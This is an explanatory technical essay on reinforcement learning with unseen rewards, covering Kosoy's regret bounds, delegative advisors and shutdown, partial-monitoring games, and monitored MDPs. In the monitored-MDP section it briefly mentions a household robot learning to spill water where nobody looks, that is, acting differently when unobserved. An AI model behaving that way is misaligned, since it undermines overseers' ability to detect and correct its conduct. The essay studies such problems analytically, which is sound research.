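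Kosoy also considers treating the dead agent as a "ghost", which continues to observe the real world but can no longer affect it. Different outcomes after death would then be different instrumental states. An agent with a simplicity prior might come to believe something like this on its own. If its observations come from a camera in a room, the simplest program that predicts them may generate video of that room indefinitely, even after someone switches the agent off. She considers relying on this too fragile to guarantee reasonable behaviour. It would make the robot's willingness to sacrifice itself depend on a false belief about what it will see.

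Death is usually also a trap, and her regret bound assumes there are no traps. One could give up on learnability and require only that the agent maximise expected utility under its prior. The model could then contain many "dead" states that all produce the same observation but have different rewards, and self-sacrifice would pose no special difficulty. However, this approach doesn't guarantee how well the agent performs in any particular environment, and computing the best policy is intractable.

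### An advisor who knows about death

Kosoy's preferred solution uses Delegative Reinforcement Learning, a framework she had developed earlier in which the agent can let an external advisor make a decision. This lets the agent avoid the traps the advisor knows about and, in the long run, act optimally given the advisor's beliefs, even if the advisor could not have worked out the optimal policy alone.

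To apply this to the bodyguard, she divides the hidden states into living and dead ones. A dead agent stays dead, and its actions have no effect. The reward in dead states can be anything. In living states, the reward may depend only on the instrumental state, and the agent must have, or be able to learn, a way of estimating it that is known to be safe. She thinks one could plausibly prove, under these or similar assumptions, that the agent learns to act well, with a reasonable regret bound. She has not proved this, and leaves the precise formulation to future work.

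The idea makes sense for the bodyguard. The robot cannot observe what happens after its own death, but people can observe what happens after a robot dies. An advisor who has seen such cases, and who cares whether the person survives, can give the robot guidance that its own experiments cannot. But if the advisor is wrong about what follows the robot's death, or wants something other than the person's survival, the robot will never observe anything that corrects the mistake.

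Kosoy expects the same mechanism to apply to shutdown. If the advisor would respond to a delegated decision by switching the agent off, and this advice is compatible with a reward function the agent considers possible, the agent would help shut itself down. She also speculates that human self-sacrifice works similarly, with a person's social environment as the advisor. People who die for their loved ones or a greater good would be following advice about the value of a world without them.

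On this account, self-sacrifice makes sense for an individual but not for humanity as a whole, because nobody would be left to advise it. Kosoy finds that restriction intuitive, but someone who would give up humanity's last resources so that other species could outlive it would disagree, and the account does not allow for that preference.

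## What it costs to learn an unseen reward

For every instrumental reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate, but the agent may get little reward while it runs that experiment. Clippy, for example, can't make paperclips while the shutter is open. An agent that sees its reward at every step doesn't have this problem, because it learns how good a choice is by making it. This difference affects how fast regret grows with the length of the run.

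### Deriving the rate

Suppose an agent has $T$ steps, and its reward at each step is between 0 and 1. It first runs $n$ experiments of $t$ steps each, then spends the rest of the run acting on the results. The experiments lose it at most $nt$. The average of $n$ independent scores is typically off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the agent may settle on a choice that is worse than the best one by about that much at every step. Its total loss is therefore about

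$$nt + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

More experiments increase the first term and reduce the second. The derivative with respect to $n$ is $t - T/(2n^{3/2})$, which is zero at $n = (T/2t)^{2/3}$. The loss is then $3\,t^{1/3}(T/2)^{2/3}$, or about $1.9\,t^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$.

For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $t = 1$, the agent should run about 6,300 experiments. It loses about 6,300 by experimenting and 12,600 through the remaining error, for a total of about 18,900. That is less than 0.02 per step, and the loss per step keeps falling as $T$ grows, so the agent does learn. An agent that sees its reward loses only about 2,000, because its error after $s$ steps is about $1/\sqrt s$ and these errors add up to about $2\sqrt T$.

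Suppose the rewards of two choices differ by 0.01 per step. Telling them apart takes about $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ trials. If the reward is visible, the agent loses only 0.01 each time it tries the worse choice, so it loses at most about 100 over all the trials. If the reward is unseen, each trial is an experiment that may lose a whole step's reward, so the agent may lose 10,000, as much as it would by making the worse choice a million times.

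A difference of 0.01 is about the worst case for a run of this length, because larger differences take fewer experiments to detect and smaller ones matter less. In the simplified shutter example, Clippy needed to look only once because one way of working the levers always left a paperclip and the other never did.

### Partial monitoring

Theorists have worked out this trade-off in detail for a simpler problem called partial monitoring. In each round, a learner picks an action and an opponent picks an outcome. Together these determine a signal, which the learner sees, and a loss, which it doesn't. A loss is like a negative reward. The learner knows in advance the loss and signal for every combination of action and outcome, and no state carries over from one round to the next. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action against the same outcomes.

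*Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) lists two familiar special cases of partial monitoring. In a bandit game, the signal is the loss of the chosen action. In a full-information game, the signal shows what every action would have lost.

The sealed valve is a small example of a harder game. In each round, the valve points left or right, and the learner either starts a pump or uses the round to inspect the valve.

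| Action | Loss if the valve points left | Loss if it points right | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the left pump | 0 | 1 | none |
| Start the right pump | 1 | 0 | none |
| Inspect | 1 | 1 | the valve's position |

Apart from the information it gives, inspecting is never the best action. If the valve points right with probability $p$, the left pump is best when $p$ is below ½ and the right pump is best when $p$ is above ½. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) defines an action's cell as the set of probabilities for which that action is best. Two actions are neighbours if their cells share a border, so the two pumps are neighbours because their cells meet at $p = ½$.

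A learner has to be able to compare neighbours. Let $\ell_a(j)$ be the loss of action $a$ under outcome $j$, and $\Phi(c, j)$ the signal from action $c$. The learner can estimate the difference between $a$ and $b$ without bias if there are scores $w_c$ such that, for every outcome $j$,

$$\ell_a(j) - \ell_b(j) = \sum_c w_c\bigl(\Phi(c, j)\bigr).$$

A game is globally observable if such scores exist for every pair of neighbours when the learner can use the signals of any action. It is locally observable if the learner needs only the signals of the two neighbours and of any other action that is equally good whenever those two are tied for best.

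The valve game is globally observable, because scoring an inspection −1 when it shows "left" and +1 when it shows "right" gives exactly the left pump's loss minus the right pump's. It is not locally observable, because the pumps give no signal and inspecting loses 1 per round at $p = ½$, where either pump loses only ½ on average.

These two conditions almost completely determine how fast regret must grow in the worst case. Small changes to the valve game produce all four possible rates. The names come from *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023).

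| Game | Class | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| The left pump works whichever way the valve points | trivial | 0 |
| The right pump shows the valve's position when it runs | easy: locally observable | $\sqrt T$ |
| The game above | hard: globally but not locally observable | $T^{2/3}$ |
| The learner cannot inspect | hopeless: not globally observable | $T$ |

In the easy version, the learner gets information by starting the right pump when the left might be better. This loses little reward when the two pumps are nearly equal, which is also when the learner needs the most information. In the hard version, an inspection loses at least half a round's reward however close the two pumps are. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) gives the same explanation for games in which losses depend linearly on an unknown parameter. The hopeless version resembles Kosoy's example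 with $a_+$ and $a_-$, where the agent's regret was half of everything it could have earned.

Several groups contributed to this classification of games in which the learner may never see its loss. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that regret is linear without global observability, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 2006 that global observability is enough for $T^{2/3}$ regret. Bartók, Foster, Pál, Rakhlin and Szepesvári proved in 2014 that no learner can beat $T^{2/3}$ in the hard games. Their classification was nearly complete but left out games with duplicate actions or with actions that are best only in a tie. Lattimore and Szepesvári filled this gap in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018), then removed a logarithmic factor from the bound for easy games in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019). *Instance-Dependent Regret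 Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives lower bounds of $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ and $T$ for linear games against an adversary, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### The valve game in numbers

Suppose the valve points right with a fixed probability $p$ in each round. The learner inspects it $n$ times, then always starts the pump that matches the more common reading. For a million rounds, the best choice is about 3,070 inspections, which keeps the expected regret to at most about 4,600 for any $p$. This expected regret is highest when $p$ is about 0.007 away from ½. A learner that saw the valve's position after every round could start the pump that matches the more common position so far, and its expected regret would never exceed about 265.

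| Rounds | Worst regret if the learner must inspect | Worst regret if it sees the valve every round |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 220 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,600 | 265 |
| 100,000,000 | 99,000 | 2,650 |

Each hundredfold increase in the number of rounds multiplies the middle column by about 21.5 and the right column by 10.

On average over a smooth prior, a learner that must inspect does much better than this. If every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, $n$ inspections leave an expected regret of $1/(4(n+1))$ per round, which shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This is because $p$ is seldom so close to ½ that the inspections leave the better pump in doubt, and when it is, starting the wrong pump loses little. An inspection loses 0.75 on average, so the total regret over $T$ rounds is about $0.75n + T/(4n)$. With a million rounds, this is smallest at about 580 inspections, where the Bayesian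 regret is about 870. This minimum grows only as $\sqrt T$. The $T^{2/3}$ rate is therefore a worst case, and matters most to someone who wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on a smooth prior.

### Labels without meanings

In partial monitoring, each round starts afresh. But in most environments the agent's actions change the state, and an experiment may leave the agent in a state it doesn't want to be in. Kosoy proves a regret bound for such environments, in a setting where the agent sees the state at every step but doesn't know what the state means.

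Her example is a robot that sorts balls into bins by weight. Some balls are solid gold and the others are solid silver. The robot sees the colour and position of every ball but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell from the state alone whether it has sorted the balls correctly. It can find out by experimenting on a ball.

The formal model has finite sets of visible states and actions. The agent has a prior over transition rules, which give the probability of each next state after each action. It knows how its reward depends on the present state and on what would follow from that state, so each transition rule $\theta$ determines a reward $R_\theta(s)$ for every state $s$. For each state, the agent also knows an experiment whose expected score equals the reward. It doesn't know which transition rule is true, so it doesn't know the reward either.

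The algorithm adapts posterior sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Kosoy adds a measuring interlude after each episode:

1. Draw a transition rule at random according to its present probability.
2. Follow the best policy for that rule for a random number of steps, uniformly distributed from 1 to $2L-1$, so that an episode lasts $L$ steps on average.
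3. Run the experiment for the state in which the episode ended.
4. Update the probabilities and start again.

The agent explores because it sometimes draws a rule that is wrong but still plausible. Random episode lengths keep its measurements representative. Suppose the agent repeats a cycle of ten states. If every episode lasted exactly 100 steps and started at the same point in the cycle, the agent would measure the same state every time and might never learn the rewards of the other nine.

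### The bound

By Kosoy's Theorem 2, there is a constant $C$, the same for all such problems, for which the algorithm satisfies

$$\limsup_{\gamma \to 1} \frac{\mathrm{Regret}(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\mathrm{est}})\,(D_{\mathrm{MB}}+1)\,(D_{\mathrm{RVO}}+1)\,(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}} \;\le\; C.$$

So as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more patient, its Bayesian regret is eventually at most about $C$ times the cube root. Kosoy multiplies all utilities by $1-\gamma$ here so that they lie between 0 and 1.

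- $t_{\mathrm{est}}$ is the longest expected duration of the reward experiment, over all states and environments.
- $\tau$ is the most that starting in the worst state instead of the best can lose a very patient agent that knows the transition rule. It is a total, measured in steps' worth of reward. If the robot can always restore the best arrangement of balls within 20 steps, $\tau$ is at most 20.
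- $D_{\mathrm{MB}}$, the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, measures the size of the set of possible reward functions. Covering the set with balls of radius $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $\varepsilon^{-D_{\mathrm{MB}}}$ of them.
- $D_{\mathrm{RVO}}$ measures how little the rewards of some states reveal about those of others. It is the length of the longest sequence of states in which nearly agreeing on the rewards of the earlier states never forces two reward functions to nearly agree on the next.

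If the robot only needs to learn which of two metals is heavier, there are just two possible reward functions. Then $D_{\mathrm{MB}}$ is 0, because two balls of any radius can cover the set, and $D_{\mathrm{RVO}}$ is 1, because one state whose reward differs between the two functions is enough to tell them apart. With ten metals whose weights could vary independently, $D_{\mathrm{MB}}$ could be as high as 10.

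To compare this rate with $T^{2/3}$, let $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the total weight of all future steps, and let $k$ be the product of the first three factors under the root. Multiplying by $T$ undoes Kosoy's scaling:

$$T \cdot \sqrt[3]{\frac{k \ln T}{T}} = T^{2/3}\,\sqrt[3]{k \ln T}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is the rate from the start of the section. The duration of an experiment again enters as a cube root, now with $\tau$ added, because an interlude may leave the agent in a bad state as well as take up its time. Kosoy sets the average episode length to

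$$L = \sqrt[3]{\frac{(\tau + t_{\mathrm{est}})^2\, T}{(D_{\mathrm{MB}}+1)\, D_{\mathrm{RVO}} \ln T}}.$$

For two metals, with $\tau + t_{\mathrm{est}} = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, this is about 193 steps. Over a million steps, the robot would stop to measure about 5,000 times. In practice, a few weighings would show which metal was heavier, so the bound is very loose for this example. It is loose because it also has to cover problems in which the possible rewards are much harder to tell apart.

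The bound doesn't depend on the size of the set of transition rules, even though the agent has to learn those too. Kosoy explains that the proof contains another term, of order $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$, that does depend on this size. The term has the same form as the regret bound for visible rewards and becomes negligible as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But she warns that it might be significant in practice, since its coefficient may be a polynomial in the number of states, and realistic models may have exponentially many states. For example, leaving out logarithms, a term of $100\sqrt T$ is larger than $T^{2/3}$ until $T$ reaches $10^{12}$. A robot with a complicated world and a simple reward may therefore lose more by learning how the world works than by measuring the reward.

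### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem requires $\tau$ to be finite, so it doesn't apply to environments with traps. If one mistake could permanently reduce the robot's reward from 1 to ½, the difference in value between the best and worst states would be $\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The algorithm would be unsafe in such an environment because it acts on randomly drawn hypotheses and runs its experiment wherever an episode ends, which is sensible only if it can recover from any mistake.

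The states also have to be visible. This excludes the full version of Clippy's box, because the sounds from inside don't reveal the shape of the metal. Kosoy started with visible states because regret analysis for POMDPs is technically more complex, and hoped to treat hidden states in a later essay.

Finally, $t_{\mathrm{est}}$ has to be finite, and Kosoy gives a sufficient condition for this. If the reward's sensitivity to predictions $n$ steps ahead shrinks at least as fast as $\lambda^n$, for some fixed $\lambda$ below 1, then some experiment has a bounded expected length. This $\lambda$ is a property of the reward, separate from the agent's discount factor. The theorem keeps the reward fixed while the agent becomes more patient, so it does not cover an agent whose reward depends on ever more distant events as its patience grows.

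### Judging only the final decision

Some later work instead judges a learner only by the quality of its final decision. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that gains a reward in every round but never observes it. The learner knows a set of possible models, each of which specifies the reward of every decision, and it announces its final decision after $T$ rounds.

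Their bounds use a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient. The learner chooses a distribution $q$ for exploring and a distribution $p$ for its final decision. The coefficient is the most that $p$ can lose under any model that $q$ would have trouble distinguishing from a reference model:

$$\inf_{p,\,q}\ \sup_{M}\ \Bigl\{\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\bigl[f^M(\pi_M) - f^M(\pi)\bigr] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q}\bigl[D_H^2(M(\pi), \bar M(\pi))\bigr] \le \varepsilon^2 \Bigr\}.$$

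Here $f^M(\pi)$ is the reward of decision $\pi$ under model $M$, $\pi_M$ is the best decision under $M$, and $\bar M$ is the reference model. The Hellinger distance $D_H$ measures how different two probability distributions are, and $\varepsilon$ is roughly $1/\sqrt T$.

In the valve game with reference model $p = ½$, the learner can set $q$ to inspect in every round. This rules out all models except those within about $\varepsilon$ of ½, so its final decision loses about $1/\sqrt T$. Getting within 0.01 of the best decision takes on the order of 10,000 inspections, regardless of the loss from each one.

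If the learner's rewards along the way count too, it has to use the same distribution for exploring and earning. Suppose it inspects with probability $\eta$. It then loses about $\eta/2$ per round by inspecting, and models up to about $\varepsilon/\sqrt\eta$ away from ½ remain in doubt, so its total loss per round is about

$$\frac{\eta}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt\eta}.$$

This has the same form as $nt + T/\sqrt n$ divided by $T$. It is smallest at $\eta = \varepsilon^{2/3}$, where it equals $1.5\,\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Over $T$ rounds, with $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt T$, the total is $1.5\,T^{2/3}$. In this game, the unseen reward increases the amount the learner loses while learning but does not slow it down much.

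Foster and colleagues also show that unseen rewards make the theory less precise. Their upper and lower bounds may differ by as much as a square, and no measure that depends only on the rewards and the Hellinger distances between pairs of models can close that gap in every case. The same gap appears when several agents learn a game in which they do see their rewards. Any problem with unseen rewards can be converted into a two-player game with visible ones. The game has to be so large that finding the informative rewards would take too much exploration, which in effect hides them.

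### Recent bounds, and whether the reward is visible

Kosoy's theorem assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) relaxes this assumption. Each hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over observations. The actual distribution can be any member of the set and can change every round, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. A robot could use precise probabilities for the objects it handles and much vaguer ones for the people around it. Regret compares the agent's reward with the highest reward it could guarantee if it knew which sets were correct.

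For environments with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$ because its analysis was weaker. The agent computes its reward from its action and observation by a known formula, so the result applies only when the reward is observed. It therefore doesn't contradict the lower bound for hard games, where the exponent of two thirds is unavoidable. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

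Hidden states alone need not lead to the slower rate. Russo, Metelli and Restelli (2025), in *Achieving $\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}(\sqrt{T})$ Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models*, prove a regret of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$ for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward in a POMDP. The agent knows how likely each observation is in each hidden state but has to learn how the states change. The result requires at least as many possible observations as states, and every action must have some chance of leading from any state to any other, which rules out traps. The agent also needs an oracle to solve the planning problem. The agent's reward is a known function of the observation, so this result, too, assumes that the reward is visible.

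Their assumptions still allow some unseen rewards. Suppose a sensor reports a valve's position correctly 90% of the time, and the agent gets an unseen reward of 1 whenever the valve points left. The agent can assign a score of 1.125 to a "left" reading and −0.125 to a "right" one. The average score is then $0.9 \times 1.125 - 0.1 \times 0.125 = 1$ when the valve points left and $0.1 \times 1.125 - 0.9 \times 0.125 = 0$ when it points right. The expected score equals the expected reward under every policy, so the agent can use the score in place of the reward.

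Russo and colleagues require that no hidden state's observation probabilities be a weighted sum of those of the other states. Suitable scores then exist for any known reward on the hidden states, as long as the sensor works the same way after every action. The faster rate should carry over to such rewards, though with a larger constant if the sensor is poor, because the scores then have to be more extreme. Unlike Clippy, the agent gets a reading at every step without giving anything up. This method may not work when there are more hidden states than possible observations. For episodic problems of that kind, Russo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate, even with visible rewards.

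Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, adds opponents who adapt to the learner's strategy, and proves upper and lower bounds on policy regret that match at about $\sqrt T$. The learner has to learn hidden dynamics against such an opponent. Arora makes no claim about unseen rewards in the abstract, so the result gives no reason to expect this faster rate when the learner must stop earning reward to measure it.

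Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) address unseen rewards in an environment with changing states in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. In their setting, the agent may see rewards only some of the time, for example when a human observer is present, and may never see some of them. They give what they describe as the first bound for this setting that holds after a finite number of samples. Earlier work proved only that agents converge eventually. One part of their algorithm ensures that the agent finds the rewards it can observe, and another learns how to act. If some rewards can never be observed, the agent converges to a minimax-optimal policy, which does as well as possible under the worst assumption about those rewards. In Kosoy's example with $a_+$ and $a_-$, the worst assumption is that whatever the agent does leads to $s_-$, so this standard would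 not help the agent choose.

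## Monitored decision processes

The learner in the valve game chooses when to inspect and loses a fixed amount each time it does. In other tasks, whether the agent sees its reward also depends on outside circumstances, such as whether a supervisor is in the room. Reinforcement learning researchers first studied the simpler case, in which the agent can always see its reward by accepting a penalty.

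### Paying to see a reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) describes an agent that, at each step, chooses an action and decides whether to see the reward for a fixed fee. The agent gets the reward either way, and it tries to maximise total reward minus total fees. One example is a clinical trial, where the rewards are patient outcomes that only expensive tests can measure.

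In the version without states, the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options. This problem is one of the hard games of partial monitoring, with a worst-case regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The best strategy is to accept the penalty for feedback for some number of rounds and then never again. If feedback isn't worth the penalty in one round, it isn't worth it in the next, because the agent has the same information and fewer rounds in which to use what it would learn.

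Deciding when to stop paying for observations is harder. Suppose option A gives an average reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 is either 0.8 or 0.2. The agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to the 0.8 case, so it expects 0.26 from B. If it pays a fee of 2 to see one result and gets a 1, its estimate for B rises to 0.385, which is still below 0.5. One observation therefore can't change its choice, and an agent that considers only one observation at a time will never pay. But two 1s in a row, which have a probability of 0.1, would raise the estimate to 0.584. With 10,000 rounds left, the chance to switch to B adds about 84 to the expected total reward, while the two observations subtract about 4.5, including the reward lost by trying B.

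Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many observations it would take to change which option the agent thinks is best. The agent pays to observe as long as the total fee for that many observations is less than the loss it expects from committing now, multiplied by a constant the designer chooses. Over 10,000 rounds with fees of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the other methods they tried, but it performed more consistently across fees.

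In environments with states, some rewards aren't worth any fee to observe. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position can't help an agent choose between policies. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a Y-shaped corridor where the agent could avoid only the last two states. Methods that estimated the value of observing each reward separately did best there. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the same methods observed rewards too often, and a method that simulated entire observation strategies did better. When the fee was high, never observing rewards did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was difficult and the agent's prior was optimistic. Krueger and colleagues warn that these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze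 and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to a Bayes-adaptive decision process, in which the agent's beliefs are part of the state.

### A monitor with its own states

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fee with a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. The paper's example is a household robot that learns from its owner's feedback and from sensors around the house. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no feedback, but the spill is just as bad.

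The joint state $s = (s^e, s^m)$ consists of the state of the environment and the state of the monitor, and the agent sees both. The joint action $a = (a^e, a^m)$ likewise has a part for each. The environment produces a true reward $r^e$, which depends only on $s^e$ and $a^e$. The monitor produces a reward $r^m$ of its own, usually a cost, and determines the shown reward $\hat r^e$, which may be the symbol $\bot$, meaning that the agent sees no reward. The agent's objective is the expected value of

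$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\bigl(r^e_t + r^m_t\bigr),$$

which contains the true reward and not the shown one. The hidden state here is the reward function, a fixed unknown parameter. What the agent does in the environment can also change the monitor, so it may have to push a button or move to a room with sensors before it can see any rewards.

The owner could instead punish the robot later, after coming home to a wet floor. But the water might dry before then, or the robot might learn to spill it where nobody looks. The true reward doesn't depend on the monitor's state, so a robot that has seen the penalty for spilling water once can infer that the penalty still applies when nobody is watching.

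Three conditions together guarantee that some algorithm learns an optimal policy when the numbers of states and actions are finite:

- The agent can reach every joint state from every other, which excludes traps.
- For every state and action in the environment, the monitor will show the reward at some point if the agent keeps exploring.
- The monitor is truthful: it shows the true reward or nothing.

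The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, an agent that never sees the reward for the opening position in chess can still learn to play optimally. Parisi and colleagues call a problem solvable if some policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent cannot distinguish from the true one. If the monitor never shows any reward, as in Kosoy's example with $a_+$ and $a_-$, they call the problem hopeless.

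### What to do with a missing reward

Standard learning algorithms need a number at every step, but counting a missing reward as 0 can make a loss look like a gain. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B gives −10 in one direction and +2 in the other. A round trip between B and C gives −1 and +1, for a total of 0. The agent can ask to see any reward without penalty. If it counts missing rewards as 0, it can ask to see the +2 but not the −10. It then appears to gain 2 per round trip between A and B, although it loses 8.

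A corridor with a button shows what the agent should do instead. The corridor has five cells, with a coin at each end and the button in the middle. Each episode starts in cell 2 and ends when the agent takes a coin. The left coin is worth 0.1 and the right coin is worth 1, but the agent knows only that each has a fixed value between 0 and 1. Pressing the button takes one step and switches the monitor on or off, and the monitor stays that way in later episodes. The agent loses 0.2 for every step that ends with the monitor on, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

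| Episode | What the agent does | Discounted total | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks to the button, switches the monitor on, takes the right coin | 0.241 | the right coin is worth 1 |
| 2 | takes the left coin | −0.100 | the left coin is worth 0.1 |
| 3 | switches the monitor off on its way to the right coin | 0.529 | nothing |
| 4 and later | takes the right coin | 0.810 | nothing |

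The second episode is necessary because the left coin is closer. If it were also worth 1, taking it would give 1 instead of 0.81. Compared with an agent that knew both values and found the monitor off, the learner loses 1.76 over the first three episodes and nothing after that.

If the agent counted missing rewards as 0, it would never switch the monitor off again, because the right coin would appear worthless with the monitor off. It would earn 0.268 per episode instead of 0.81. If it skipped every step with a missing reward, it would learn nothing about how to act with the monitor off, and its behaviour would depend on the values it started with.

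The solution is a reward model. For each state and action in the environment, the agent records the average of the rewards it has seen, $R(s^e, a^e)$, and uses this average whether or not the monitor is on. It then learns the long-run value $Q$ of each joint action by the usual update with step size $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[R(s^e,a^e) + r^m + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

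Parisi and colleagues prove that, under the three conditions, this converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries everything infinitely often and its exploration gradually dies out.

They compared it with four alternatives in a nine-cell grid. The goal gives a reward of 1, and monitoring subtracts 0.2 per step. In the easiest task, the agent asks to see each reward separately. Another task adds cells with a reward of −10. In the hardest, the agent has to switch the monitor on and off with a button, and the monitor starts each episode in a random state.

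| Treatment of a missing reward | Ask | Ask, with penalties | Button, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| count it as 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| skip the update | fails | fails | fails |
| learn separate values for the two kinds of reward and maximise their sum | optimal | optimal | fails |
| learn separate values and choose the environment action first | optimal | optimal | fails |
| use the reward model | optimal | optimal | optimal |

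Each method settled on the same policies in all 100 runs, within 10,000 steps. The agent that counted missing rewards as 0 walked across the −10 cells with the monitor off. The agent that maximised the sum got stuck against a wall in one corner, because one set of values favoured the safe path and the other the quickest way to end the episode. The agent that chose its environment action first reached the goal safely but never switched the monitor off, since the button was not on its best path. When rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw its reward learned up to twice as fast as the agent with the reward model.

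### Why optimism fails

Many learning algorithms explore optimistically. The agent values anything it hasn't tried at the most it could be worth, then corrects the estimate from experience. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor much like the one above to show how this fails. An optimistic agent values both coins at 1, so it takes the left coin, which is closer, and has no reason to accept the penalty for monitoring. Because it doesn't see the reward, its estimate stays at 1 and it does the same in every later episode.

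Posterior sampling can fail for a similar reason. The agent never presses the button unless some hypothesis makes pressing it worthwhile in itself. The reward experiments in Kosoy's algorithm avoid this problem.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling separate exploration from reward altogether. At each step $t$, the agent finds the joint state and action it has tried least often, $N$ times so far. If $\log t / N$ exceeds a threshold $\bar\beta$, it goes there by the quickest route it knows, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. To learn these routes, it needs only a record of where it has been, which it can always see. If it can reach any of $K$ state-action pairs within $D$ steps on average, the expected share of its time spent exploring is less than

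$$\frac{KD}{t}\left(\frac{\log t}{\bar\beta} + 1\right).$$

With 100 pairs, $D = 20$ and $\bar\beta = 1$, this is about 3% after a million steps.

They tested the method in several small environments with five kinds of monitor. One hid nonzero rewards at random half the time. The others required the agent to ask, press a button, find which of several experts was available, or carry out a sequence of penalized actions in the right order. The five baselines included optimistic starting values and bonuses for rarely tried actions. Over 100 runs, theirs was the only method that found the optimal policy most of the time in every combination of environment and monitor. Optimistic starting values worked best when the environment was deterministic and every reward was visible, but failed even when rewards were only hidden at random.

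### Rewards that may never appear

An agent that explores until it has seen every reward will never stop if some rewards never appear. Kazemipour and colleagues address this by alternating between two kinds of episode. In an "optimise" episode, the agent assumes that any reward it has never seen is the lowest possible. This assumption alone would also keep it away from rewards that it could see but hasn't yet, so in an "observe" episode it ignores the task and tries to see new rewards.

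In observe episodes, the agent needs to estimate how likely the monitor is to show a reward that it has not shown in $n$ attempts. The agent uses an upper bound, $1 - e^{-\beta/n}$. With $\beta = 5$, the bound is 0.39 after 10 attempts, 0.049 after 100 and 0.005 after 1,000. Because the bound shrinks but never reaches zero, the agent gives less and less weight to observing a reward that never appears, but never treats its appearance as impossible.

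By their sample bound, the policy is, with high probability, within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case policy at all but about

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of joint states and actions, $H$ is the longest possible episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability that the monitor shows a reward. A monitor that works 5% of the time therefore makes the bound 20 times as large as one that always works. They show in a simpler setting that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable. The other factors make the bound impractical. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000, and in their experiments they chose the algorithm's settings by hand.

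In one of those experiments, a treasure chest gives 1, gold bars give 0.1 and a snake gives −10. Some other cells also give −10, but the monitor never shows this penalty. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. The earlier method based on visit counts kept entering those cells, because it started with random estimates of their rewards and nothing corrected them. An agent that knew in advance how the 5% monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps. Across 48 benchmark tasks, the new algorithm did better than the earlier method in 43 and about as well in the other 5.

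The experiment with the snake favours pessimism, because the hidden cells have the lowest possible reward. Kazemipour and colleagues also describe a choice in which pessimism may be a mistake. Going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never sees which. Their agent goes up, even if the treasure is on the left. This policy would still be optimal by the theorem's standard, which is performance under the worst assumption rather than under the true rewards.

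A Bayesian agent would instead average over its prior. Total reward is a sum, so by the averaging identity this is the same as replacing each unseen reward with its expected value. The pessimistic agent replaces it with the lowest possible value. With the rewards from the experiment, the Bayesian agent goes left only if it gives the treasure a probability above 0.918, because a snake would reduce its reward so much. So for most priors, the two agents would make the same choice.

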